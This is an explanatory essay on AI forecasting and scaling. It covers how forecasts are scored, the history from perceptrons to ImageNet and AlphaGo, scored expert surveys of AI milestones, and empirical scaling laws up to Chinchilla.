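# Scaling pattern-recognition systems: whether their new abilities surprise observers, and how the forecasts have fared

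## What counts as a surprise, and how a forecast is scored

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers fit those parameters to examples instead of writing rules by hand. A pattern-recognition system is any neural network that gets its abilities this way, such as a program that labels photographs or the language model behind a chatbot. Scaling means training such a system with more parameters, data and computation while keeping the method broadly the same. Researchers have disputed for decades whether scaling would produce broad competence, and whether anyone could predict what larger systems would be able to do. Recorded forecasts are the best evidence on the second question, but they are easy to misread without a clear idea of what counts as a surprise and how to score a prediction.

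### Fitting, scaling and measuring

The parameters start as random numbers. During training, the network receives an input and produces an output, and a procedure called backpropagation works out which small change to each parameter would bring the output closer to the right answer. The training program makes those changes and moves on to the next example. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next word. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that nobody types in facts like "apples grow on trees". Developers choose the learning procedure and the data, then test the finished model to find out what it can do.

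Loss is the average error of a model's predictions on held-out data, which developers keep out of training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its error on one word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.61, and certainty in the right word gives zero. As developers add parameters, data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP), loss falls smoothly enough for researchers to fit formulas, called scaling laws, to it.

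People usually care less about a system's loss than about whether it can add, translate or write a program. They measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates one system from another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects. When MMLU appeared in 2020, the language model GPT-3 scored about 43%, against roughly 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models then scored in the high 80s. High scores can also mislead, because test questions leak into training data and developers tune their systems to well-known tests.

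Models with lower loss tend to score higher on most benchmark tasks, but the score on any single task can stay flat for a long time and then change quickly.

### Three events that people call a surprise

An ability looks sudden to observers when scores stay very low across several model sizes and then rise steeply with a small further increase in scale. CSET gives the example of three-digit addition, which language models did badly until they reached a certain size. Researchers have debated whether such "emergent abilities" are real or result from how the tests are scored.

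Some of the sharpness certainly depends on the measuring stick. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale of general capability and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve for each benchmark along that scale:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − m)))

Here c is the system's general capability, m is the capability at which the score is 50%, and k sets the steepness. Moving from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/k units of capability, which is 4.4 units when k is 1 and 44 when k is 0.1. The same steady growth in capability can therefore look sudden on one benchmark and gradual on another. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that a small step in score may be a giant step in capability, or the opposite, and that the intervals on Epoch AI's combined scale also depend on modelling assumptions.

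An ability that nobody had tested for is a different kind of surprise, because there are no earlier scores to compare it with. CSET notes that researchers sometimes find simple techniques, long after training, that improve a model dramatically. For example, asking models to "think step by step" made them much better at mathematical tasks with no further training. It is therefore far easier to show by testing that a model has an ability than to show that it doesn't.

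Another kind of surprise is early arrival, in which an ability that people had already named and built a test for appears before the date they forecast. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes a contest in which paid forecasters in 2021 expected the best score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, to pass 50% in 2025. A system scored 50.3% by the end of June 2022.

Each of these can happen without the others. Suppose the best score on a benchmark that everybody knows about goes 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 in successive years. The scores rise in a straight line, but if forecasters in the first year expected gains of between three and six points a year, their highest forecast for the fifth year was 34, far below the actual 50. Conversely, someone who has estimated k and m correctly can name the year in which scores on a steep benchmark will rise sharply. Nobody made a forecast about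 an unasked ability, and a researcher who later writes a test for it and runs it on older models may find that their scores had been rising gradually for years.

A smooth scaling curve is also not enough to predict a date, because it is plotted against compute, while most forecasts are stated in calendar years. A dated forecast therefore combines a guess about economics (how large a system companies will pay to train by then) with a guess about science (what a system of that size can do). A forecaster who is right about the science can still miss the date by years by misjudging the economics.

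### What a forecast looks like, and what it has to beat

A forecast for a yes-or-no question is most naturally a probability. The question needs a deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome. The usual standard is the "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) use this test in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* to pick out badly specified questions in their older data.

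Forecasts about arrival times often come as a median date, which the forecaster thinks is equally likely to be too early or too late. For a group, the median forecast is the middle one of its members' answers. A median alone doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Two people may both give 2040, one with a range of 2035 to 2045 and the other with a range of 2026 to 2080. If the event happens in 2027, the first forecast has failed badly and the second has not. This is why contests ask for ranges, such as an interval that should contain the true value nine times in ten, and then count how often it did. However, Eli Lifland, who took part in the MATH contest, observed that the platform limited how wide a distribution he could enter on some questions.

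Probabilities over different time spans must also be consistent with each other. If an event has a constant, independent chance f each year, the chance of at least one occurrence in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with a 1% annual risk, which comes to 63.4% over a century. At 10% a year, the five-year figure is 41%, so people who answer "10%" to both the one-year and the five-year question have made an arithmetical mistake, whether or not the event occurs.

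A forecast is judged by how much more accurate it is than a method that takes no insight. The two standard baselines are no change, which repeats the present value, so a score of 40% now means 40% next year, and trend extrapolation, which extends the past curve, so a score that went from 30% to 40% goes on to 50%. Extrapolation still requires choosing what to extend. If a benchmark score went from 60% to 80%, a straight line puts it at 100% next year and an impossible 120% the year after. Extending the odds by the same ratio instead (1.5 to 1, then 4 to 1) gives about 91% next year.

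Both baselines are harder to beat than they sound. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including specialists and superforecasters (people who were highly accurate in earlier tournaments). Individual participants comfortably outdid a sample of the educated public but failed to beat either baseline. The group's median forecast did better, but there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change baseline and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. The mix of questions helped the baselines, because many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change baseline does very badly on a benchmark whose score doubles within a year.

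### The Brier score

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the United States Weather Bureau, wanted a way to score rain forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to state probabilities they didn't believe. The Brier score for a single forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The overall score is the average across all questions, and lower is better.

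| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Under this rule, a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by announcing the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is q but announces p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. For example, if she believes the chance is 30%, her expected score is 0.21 if she announces 30%, 0.25 if she announces 50%, and 0.30 if she announces 0%.

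Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, scored ten forecasts from a period when it rained three times. He added the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones. The forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who couldn't tell one day from another, but knew the overall frequency in advance and said 30% every time, would have scored 0.42. The 0.19 means little without this comparison, because the forecaster's skill is the difference between the two scores.

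The same caution applies to any Brier score reported alone. Answering 50% to every question yields 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists scores of 0.121 for the general public and 0.096 for superforecasters on ForecastBench, a collection of real-world questions. But someone who correctly gives a 2% chance to each of many events that have a 2% chance of happening will average about 0.02 without special talent, so scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions.

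### Why one outcome proves little, and why five may prove little more

Suppose Anna gives an event a 10% chance, Ben gives it 50%, and it happens. Anna scores 0.81 and Ben 0.25, where lower is better. If they make the same forecasts on ten such questions and the event happens in one, as Anna's 10% implies, her average is 0.09 and his is still 0.25. Someone who looked only at the one event that happened would wrongly rank Ben above Anna. That outcome is some evidence for Ben's view, though not conclusive, because it was five times as likely on his view as on Anna's. Had she said 1%, it would have been fifty times as likely.

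After the first year of his contest, Steinhardt thought AI experts had underestimated progress even more than the professional forecasters had. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he reported that the experts had done pretty well and that his impression had reversed.

More questions help only if they are separate, and benchmarks mostly are not. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how different benchmarks rank the same models and finds a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median is 0.68 between benchmarks of different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Part of this is an artefact, because almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. Even so, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single underlying component accounts for about half the variation in scores. That component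 may reflect one deep ability or companies paying to improve everything at once, and the scores look much the same in either case.

So a forecaster who fails to foresee one improvement in training will miss on every benchmark it lifts. By a standard formula, if n results all have correlation r with one another, their average is as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent results. For five benchmarks with r at 0.73, that is about 1.3. This is only a rough estimate, because Epoch AI measured agreement between rankings of models, not between forecasters' errors. Still, five benchmarks that all beat expectations in the same year amount to much less than five pieces of evidence.

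### Traps in judging a record

Most old predictions are too vague to score. "Machines will soon rival human thought," for example, can't be proved wrong because it gives no date and no test. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts of ten years or more but learned little, because the forecasters had rarely stated their claims precisely or put a number on their confidence, and most of the forecasts had no baseline for comparison.

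People tend to remember a pundit's correct predictions and forget the wrong ones, which can be remedied by publishing the complete list. The State of AI Report, an annual review, does this for its own predictions. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it graded through 2026, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits get half credit. However, its authors grade their own predictions, including deciding which count as partial hits. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, acknowledges the same weakness in its internal records, where the person who made a prediction typically also scores it.

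The choice of questions can determine whether progress looks surprising and whether forecasters look accurate. Epoch AI suspects that tests on which the best systems do poorly attract attention. Scores near zero can hardly fall, so a collection of today's failures will make next year's progress look like a surge. Questions can also be too easy, as in Tetlock and colleagues' example of judging Pakistan more likely than Iceland to become a nuclear power. Pooling questions may hide errors that cancel. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from a public forecasting site and found no overall bias. When he separated them by type, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The results can fairly be read as showing that forecasters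 were unbiased or that they were too cautious about AI, depending on which questions one counts.

After the fact, people also argue that they were nearly right, and sometimes they have a case. The 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day the question closed, so a deadline one day earlier would have changed the score substantially. But a judge who accepts this argument from one side has to accept it from the other, including when something happened but nearly did not.

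Shifting definitions distort forecasts most over long periods. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Switching between those two targets moves the forecast by 69 years. A sceptic may decide, once a machine passes a test, that the test never measured intelligence, and an enthusiast may quietly lower a goal and declare it reached. Careful wording reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses a prediction its author made that January, that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. Within months the author concluded that the prediction had failed, but later found the case more ambiguous when scoring it.

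## 1958 to 2019: could learned pattern recognition be enough?

Early publicity for pattern-recognition systems consisted largely of claims that nobody could score. The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (July 1958) announced that Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had proved the concept of a machine he called the perceptron, which perceives and identifies its surroundings "without any human training or control". The New York Times reported that the Navy expected such a machine to walk, talk, write, reproduce and be conscious of its own existence, but neither publication gave a deadline or a test for these claims.

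The evidence was much narrower. The pilot model was still about a year from completion, and Rosenblatt's results came from simulations on a commercial IBM 704 computer. The machine he later built had a grid of 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*. The Office of Naval Research described a simple design in which the sensors connect at random to a middle set of units, which drive on-or-off outputs. The outputs mean nothing at first, but as the machine receives more examples, changes in the middle units tie each output to one class of shape, such as squares or triangles. The machine's memory consists of these altered pathways, not stored copies of the images.

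### What one layer cannot do

By 1960 Rosenblatt and his colleagues had shown that a perceptron will find the right settings in a finite number of steps, provided that such settings exist. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, asked for which tasks they exist. They defined a perceptron as a device that adds up evidence from many small tests on a picture X:

output = 1 if a₁φ₁(X) + … + aₙφₙ(X) > θ, and 0 otherwise

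Each φ is a test that returns 0 or 1, each a is its weight, and θ is a threshold. Training changes only the weights and the threshold. Minsky and Papert give the example of a seesaw with pebbles on some of its seven marked positions. If each pebble is weighted by its distance from the middle, negative on the left and positive on the right, the sum exceeds zero exactly when the seesaw tips to the right.

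Exclusive-or is a simple task that defeats this scheme. The output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. If each test looks at a single input, the weights must meet four conditions:

- neither input on: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first on: a₁ > θ
- only the second on: a₂ > θ
- both on: a₁ + a₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives a₁ + a₂ > 2θ. Since θ is zero or more, 2θ is at least θ, so a₁ + a₂ must exceed θ, which contradicts the last condition. More training can't help, because no correct weights exist.

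Adding a hidden layer, a set of units between the inputs and the output, solves the problem. One hidden unit switches on when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 (at least one input is on), and another switches on when x₁ + x₂ < 1.5 (not both are on). The output switches on when both hidden units are on.

| Inputs | "At least one" unit | "Not both" unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
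| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden units recode the inputs so that the two cases that should produce "on" become identical, and a single threshold separates them from the rest.

Minsky and Papert cared more about tasks such as telling whether a drawing is all in one piece. Suppose each test covers only a small patch of a long figure, so no test covers both ends. The figure starts out in two pieces. Changing either end joins them, but changing both leaves two pieces again. If each change alone must push the total above the threshold, both together push it higher still, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the broken figure as connected. This is exclusive-or again, with the two ends as inputs. Tests that cover more of the picture would help, but they have to grow with the picture. For example, to tell whether the number of black squares is odd or even, at least one test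 must cover the whole picture.

Researchers in 1969 knew that hidden layers could compute exclusive-or but, according to the course chapter *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, had no efficient way to train them. A small change to a weight feeding an on/off unit usually leaves the unit's output the same, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works on units with a smooth response, where every small change has a small effect.

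In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) described a network of that period that learned exclusive-or after 2,232 training cycles. He wondered whether to be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly. He also thought that people had misread *Perceptrons*, his book with Minsky, as proof that neural networks were a dead end. It proved much less, he said, and more than half of it concerns what perceptrons can do. But he conceded that the book had wrongly suggested that one-layer machines were central to the field. He also admitted that he and Minsky had written it with some hostility, because they thought practical applications of networks were wasting money and effort.

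In an epilogue to the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert predicted that networks trained by small corrections would fail on large problems, because training would get stuck in poor solutions, need enormous weights or take too long. Yuxi Liu's essay *The Perceptron Controversy* calls this their "anti-scaling hypothesis". According to Liu, neural networks declined in the 1960s because researchers had no technical means of scaling them, and revived in the 1980s once backpropagation provided one. The 1988 prediction had no date, but it was clear about the direction, and later events contradicted it.

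### John loves Mary

Also in 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which attacked networks from another side. "Connectionism" was the name for the view that networks of simple units explain the mind. Their best-known argument concerns systematicity, the way in which some mental abilities come in families, and it runs as follows:

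1. Whoever can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". A tourist with a phrase book may know how to ask for the station and not for the bill, but nobody's command of their own language has gaps like that.
2. This regularity is too general to be an accident, so a theory of the mind should explain why it holds.
3. A system that manipulates symbols explains it. Both thoughts contain the same parts in different positions, and the machinery that assembles one can assemble the other.
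4. In a network, a thought is a unit or a pattern of activity. An engineer can build a network that represents "John loves Mary" and cannot represent "Mary loves John" as easily as one that represents both.
5. Networks as such therefore don't explain systematicity. If an engineer adds parts and positions to one, it becomes hardware for a symbol system, and the symbols do the explaining.

The conclusion is a dilemma for connectionists, whose theory is either inadequate or only a description of how brains implement symbols.

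Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, replied with a way of representing structure in a network without symbols. In a simple example, John is the vector (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1), while the role of lover is also (1, 0) and the role of beloved is (0, 1). Adding John and Mary gives (1, 1) whoever loves whom. Smolensky multiplied every number in a name by every number in its role, then added the two resulting vectors. "John loves Mary" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "Mary loves John" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), and multiplying either one by the lover vector recovers who is doing the loving. In 1990 David Chalmers, a philosopher, trained a network to turn compressed codes for active sentences directly into codes for their passives, without unpacking the words, and it worked on sentences outside its training examples.

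Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that these networks showed only that a network can be systematic, when the task was to explain why minds must be. Kenneth Aizawa, another philosopher, made the same objection to symbol systems, because one can write a grammar that produces "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". His point is a good one, and it weakens the fourth step, since symbol systems can also be built to be unsystematic. No one in 1988 could settle the remaining empirical question of whether a network learns this regularity when its training data are full of it.

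### ImageNet and Go

The ImageNet challenge, a competition in labelling photographs, changed more minds than any reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Programs had to assign photographs to 1,000 categories, and the main measure was how often the right label was not among a program's five guesses. The best error rate was about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network that reached 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry. At the previous year's rate of improvement, the best error rate would have been about 23 or 24%.

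The design was based on networks of the 1980s, with some technical improvements, but the main change was the amount of data and computation. The network had about 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics processors for five to six days. Other groups adopted the approach, and the winning error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015. This was strong evidence against the 1988 prediction that such networks would not scale. It had little bearing on systematicity, because a program can label a photograph "dog" without representing who is doing what to whom.

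Forecasts about the board game Go were more clearly wrong, because people had named dates. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at the game. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, reluctantly guessed ten years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached about the same figure that year in *Superintelligence* by extending the recent trend of programs gaining roughly one rank a year. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo system beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Lee had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1.

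The two forecasts from 2014 put the event around 2024, but it took only about a fifth of the predicted time. Neither forecast included a probability or a range, and two guesses are little evidence. Extrapolating the trend failed because the trend reflected progress in one technique, a search through randomly played-out games. DeepMind combined that search with neural networks that had learned to recognise promising moves and positions, and used far more hardware than earlier Go programmers had.

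AlphaGo did not settle whether pattern recognition was enough. Its networks learned from human games and from games against itself, but programmers supplied the search procedure and the rules of Go. People who thought networks needed help from other methods could count it as a success, and so could people who trusted in computation.

### Build it in, or let it learn

By the end of the decade the dispute had turned to how much structure engineers should build into a machine by hand. Three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, had made the case for data in 2009 in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They argued that because human language is too untidy for a compact theory and the web supplies trillions of words of examples, simple models with a great deal of data would beat elaborate models with less. One of their examples was a program that filled holes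 in photographs with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm did poorly with thousands of pictures to draw on and well with millions. The language models they preferred were mostly tables of word counts, so the argument for data did not at first depend on neural networks.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, made the argument about computation. The cost of computing falls exponentially, but researchers plan as if they will always have today's amount, so they build in their own knowledge of the subject. That helps at first and satisfies the researcher. Later it holds progress back, and a general method that can use much more computation overtakes it. Sutton supports this with four histories:

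- In chess, deep search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game.
- Go followed the same course twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search.
- Statistical methods won a speech recognition contest in the 1970s against programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.
- In vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

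He predicts that, over the long run, search and learning will beat methods with more human knowledge built in. He gives no date, names no ability that will appear, and doesn't claim that the networks of 2019 would be enough. He also chose his historical cases after the winners were known. He notes that even in vision, engineers built in convolution, which applies the same detector across the whole image.

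Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman took the opposite view in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They distinguished pattern recognition from building models of the world, which people use to explain what they see, imagine alternatives and plan. They drew on findings from psychology that infants expect objects to persist and people to have goals, and that children learn a new concept from one or a few examples. Their main example was the video game Frostbite. A DeepMind network trained on about 924 hours of play, while the human it was compared with had practised for two. An improved version eventually reached 96% of the human's score, but only 3.5% after two hours of play. They also doubted that such a system could switch to a new goal, such as losing as quickly as possible, without retraining. They predicted that machines would need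 some grasp of physics, psychology and causes to learn as people do, whether engineers built it in or the machines learned it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, gave the broadest critique in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). "Deep learning" means training networks with many layers, and he raised ten objections to it:

1. It needs huge amounts of data, whereas a person can learn an invented word from one definition.
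2. What it learns is shallow and transfers badly. A system that played the game Breakout well failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle.
3. It has no natural way to represent hierarchy, such as a clause inside another clause.
4. It struggles to draw conclusions that a text only implies.
5. People can't easily see why it gives the answers it does.
6. It doesn't combine well with knowledge that people already have, such as the laws of physics.
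7. It can't inherently distinguish causes from correlations.
8. It presumes a stable world, which suits Go better than politics or economics.
9. It approximates well, but small changes to an image can fool it, so users can't fully trust it.
10. It is hard to engineer with, because success in one setting doesn't guarantee success in the next.

Marcus concluded that deep learning might be approaching its limits. He did not want to abandon it, but thought researchers would have to supplement it with other tools, including symbols, to reach artificial general intelligence (roughly, a machine with a person's flexible, wide-ranging competence). He gave no date or measurable threshold, and made his more specific claims later.

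He had good evidence for the networks of his day. Lake and Marco Baroni, for example, had trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When the training examples included "jump" only on its own, the network got almost no combinations such as "jump twice" right, even though it had learned the same combinations with other verbs. This closely matches the failure that Fodor and Pylyshyn had described thirty years earlier.

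Marcus and Sutton contradict each other less than it seems. Marcus qualified most of his objections with "thus far", so a later network could overcome several of them without refuting his conclusion. Sutton wrote about the long run, so a stall in any particular year would not refute him either. The main disagreement is over what to build in. Sutton's examples of what engineers should leave out include objects, space and multiple agents, while Lake and his colleagues thought a learner needs early knowledge centred on objects and agents. A fair test would compare systems with and without such knowledge as data and computation grow, but none of these authors said how much data or computation would be enough to decide the question.

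### Thirty-two milestones

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The survey is best known for its forecasts of when machines will outdo people at every task, but it also asked about 32 specific milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. For each milestone, respondents estimated the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

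Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the median answers six and a half years later. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of trying, so he allowed a year for the attempt and scored the forecasts for the first five and a half years. He estimated from the stated probabilities that the experts had expected about 9 milestones in that time, and he judged that 10 had happened. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19.

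That score beats the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, but only narrowly beats a harder baseline. Someone who knew in advance that 10 would happen, and gave each of the 32 a 31% chance, would have scored about 0.21. The experts did not know this, so even matching that score would have been respectable.

Levermore also tested whether more cautious or bolder forecasts would have scored better. Multiplying or dividing all the experts' waiting times by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27, though his summary and main text disagree about which figure goes with which change. Using a factor of 1.2 instead gave 0.25 for later dates and 0.21 for earlier ones. These differences partly reflect his method, which rounded each forecast down to the nearest stated probability. A milestone with a 50% chance at five years counted as 50%, but once its date moved to six years, it fell outside the window and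 counted as 10%.

The overall pace was therefore about right, but it concealed errors in opposite directions. Levermore found that AI had moved faster than the experts expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same milestones by their median dates and found six forecasts too early and six too late. A selection shows the pattern:

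| Milestone | Experts' median date | When it happened, in Alexander's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Write code for simple algorithms such as quicksort | 2026 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | not yet |
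| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | not yet |

Alexander was impressed until he looked at the survey that Grace ran in the summer of 2022, which used the same wording but mostly different respondents. By his count, nine milestones had now happened, all of them earlier than the new panel's median date. The panel had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some of the nine had happened before the survey went out. For example, the experts expected a machine to play poker at championship level in 2027, but one had already done so in 2019. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones that the experts had placed between four and ten years away.

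He suggests that respondents pick a distance that sounds reasonable, such as five or ten years, whatever year it is. The medians would have stayed the same from one survey to the next if respondents had been tracking fixed dates, and would have moved six years later if they had only been stating distances. The typical date moved three years later. If he is right, the 2016 panel's success was partly due to timing. ChatGPT's role supports him, because it alone accounted for about half of the milestones reached, so someone who scored the 2016 forecasts a few months before Levermore did would probably have found the experts too optimistic.

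The forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. Respondents gave a median of ten years for when a machine would have an even chance of composing a top-forty song, but they put the chance at 27.5% when the question asked how likely this was within ten years.

Both scorings also depend on who judged the milestones. Levermore judged them himself, called his rulings somewhat subjective and gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the true number achieved. He thought his total was probably low because he counted only public results, while the survey had asked what was feasible. Alexander marks speech transcription and reconstructing a 3D scene from video as achieved in his table for the 2016 survey, but as not achieved in his table for 2022. Neither man could yet test the panel's most distant dates, which included 2051 for matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics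 competition, and 2066 for proving theorems worthy of a leading mathematics journal.

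## 2017 to 2022: loss becomes predictable, and the argument that prediction is enough

The people who answered Grace's survey were guessing when machines would be able to do whole tasks. At the end of 2017, a team at the Chinese technology company Baidu showed that researchers could accurately forecast how far a network's error would fall as its training data grew, a much narrower question. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks to translate, predict text, label photographs and transcribe speech. For each task, they cut the training data into portions, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the network size that did best with each portion, so that a shortage of parameters would not hide the effect of the data.

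In all four fields the error followed a power law:

error = a × m^b

Here m is the number of training examples, a is a constant and b is a negative exponent. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor, so the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The last two columns below follow from the measured exponents.

| Task | Exponent b | Fall in error when data doubles | Data needed to halve the error |
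|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.0656 | 4% | 39,000 times as much |
| Translation | −0.128 | 8% | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Labelling photographs | −0.309 | 19% | 9 times |

Theorists had mostly derived exponents of −0.5 or −1, which would mean that halving the error takes four times or twice the data, respectively. The real curves were much flatter, and nobody could have known their slopes without measuring them.

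Hestness and colleagues also found that a better network design lowered the whole line without changing its slope. The better design reduced error by a fixed percentage, while adding data kept reducing it further. In word prediction, two quite different kinds of network had almost exactly the same exponent. These results gave some support to Sutton's argument against building human knowledge into systems, at least for the designs tested.

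The straight line holds only over a middle range. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the networks did little better than guessing. With enough data, the error rate must eventually stop falling, because some errors are unavoidable (on a mislabelled photograph, for example), though none of the real tasks had reached that point.

### Adding parameters and compute

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) did the same for language models in more detail. Most of them worked at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. They trained transformers, a network design from 2017, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They measured text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

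They varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the network's shape, which hardly affected the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. They mostly kept the same length of training and the same schedule for the learning rate, which sets how large a correction the training program makes at each step.

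They found three power laws, each of which holds when nothing else is in short supply:

- loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- loss is proportional to D^−0.095, where D is the number of training tokens
- loss is proportional to C^−0.050, where C is compute, spent in the best way

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts loss by 21%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. The improvement was slow but regular. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude, with no sign of deviation at the largest amounts of compute, so a company could estimate what loss a given budget would achieve before spending it.

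Kaplan and his colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory of why the laws hold, but they worked out where the laws must fail. By their calculation, the best use of a growing compute budget needs only slowly growing amounts of data, so the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than that much data allows. The two curves cross at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days of compute (a petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations), a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7. The researchers warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and thought the crossing was still many orders of magnitude away.

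Kaplan and colleagues advised using extra compute mainly to train larger models, writing that "big models may be more important than big data." Hoffmann's team at DeepMind later summarized the advice: with ten times as much compute, make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens.

### Chinchilla

That advice was wrong, and it took a more careful version of the same experiment to show it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best balance between parameters and data in three ways:

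1. They fixed the size of a model and trained it for four different lengths of time, then looked for the size that gave the lowest loss at each level of compute.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes within each. Loss plotted against size forms a valley, and the bottom of the valley is the best size for that budget.
3. They fitted one formula to all the final losses.

All three indicated that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much data.

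The learning-rate schedule explains much of the disagreement with Kaplan. Training works best when the learning rate has dropped to a low value by the end of the run. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every model and measured the loss along the way, but a model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule was planned to end there. This made short training runs look worse than they were, which hid how much the ideal amount of data grows with the compute budget. Kaplan's models were also mostly smaller. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) mentions that Kaplan left out the vocabulary parameters when counting a model's size, which may also have contributed.

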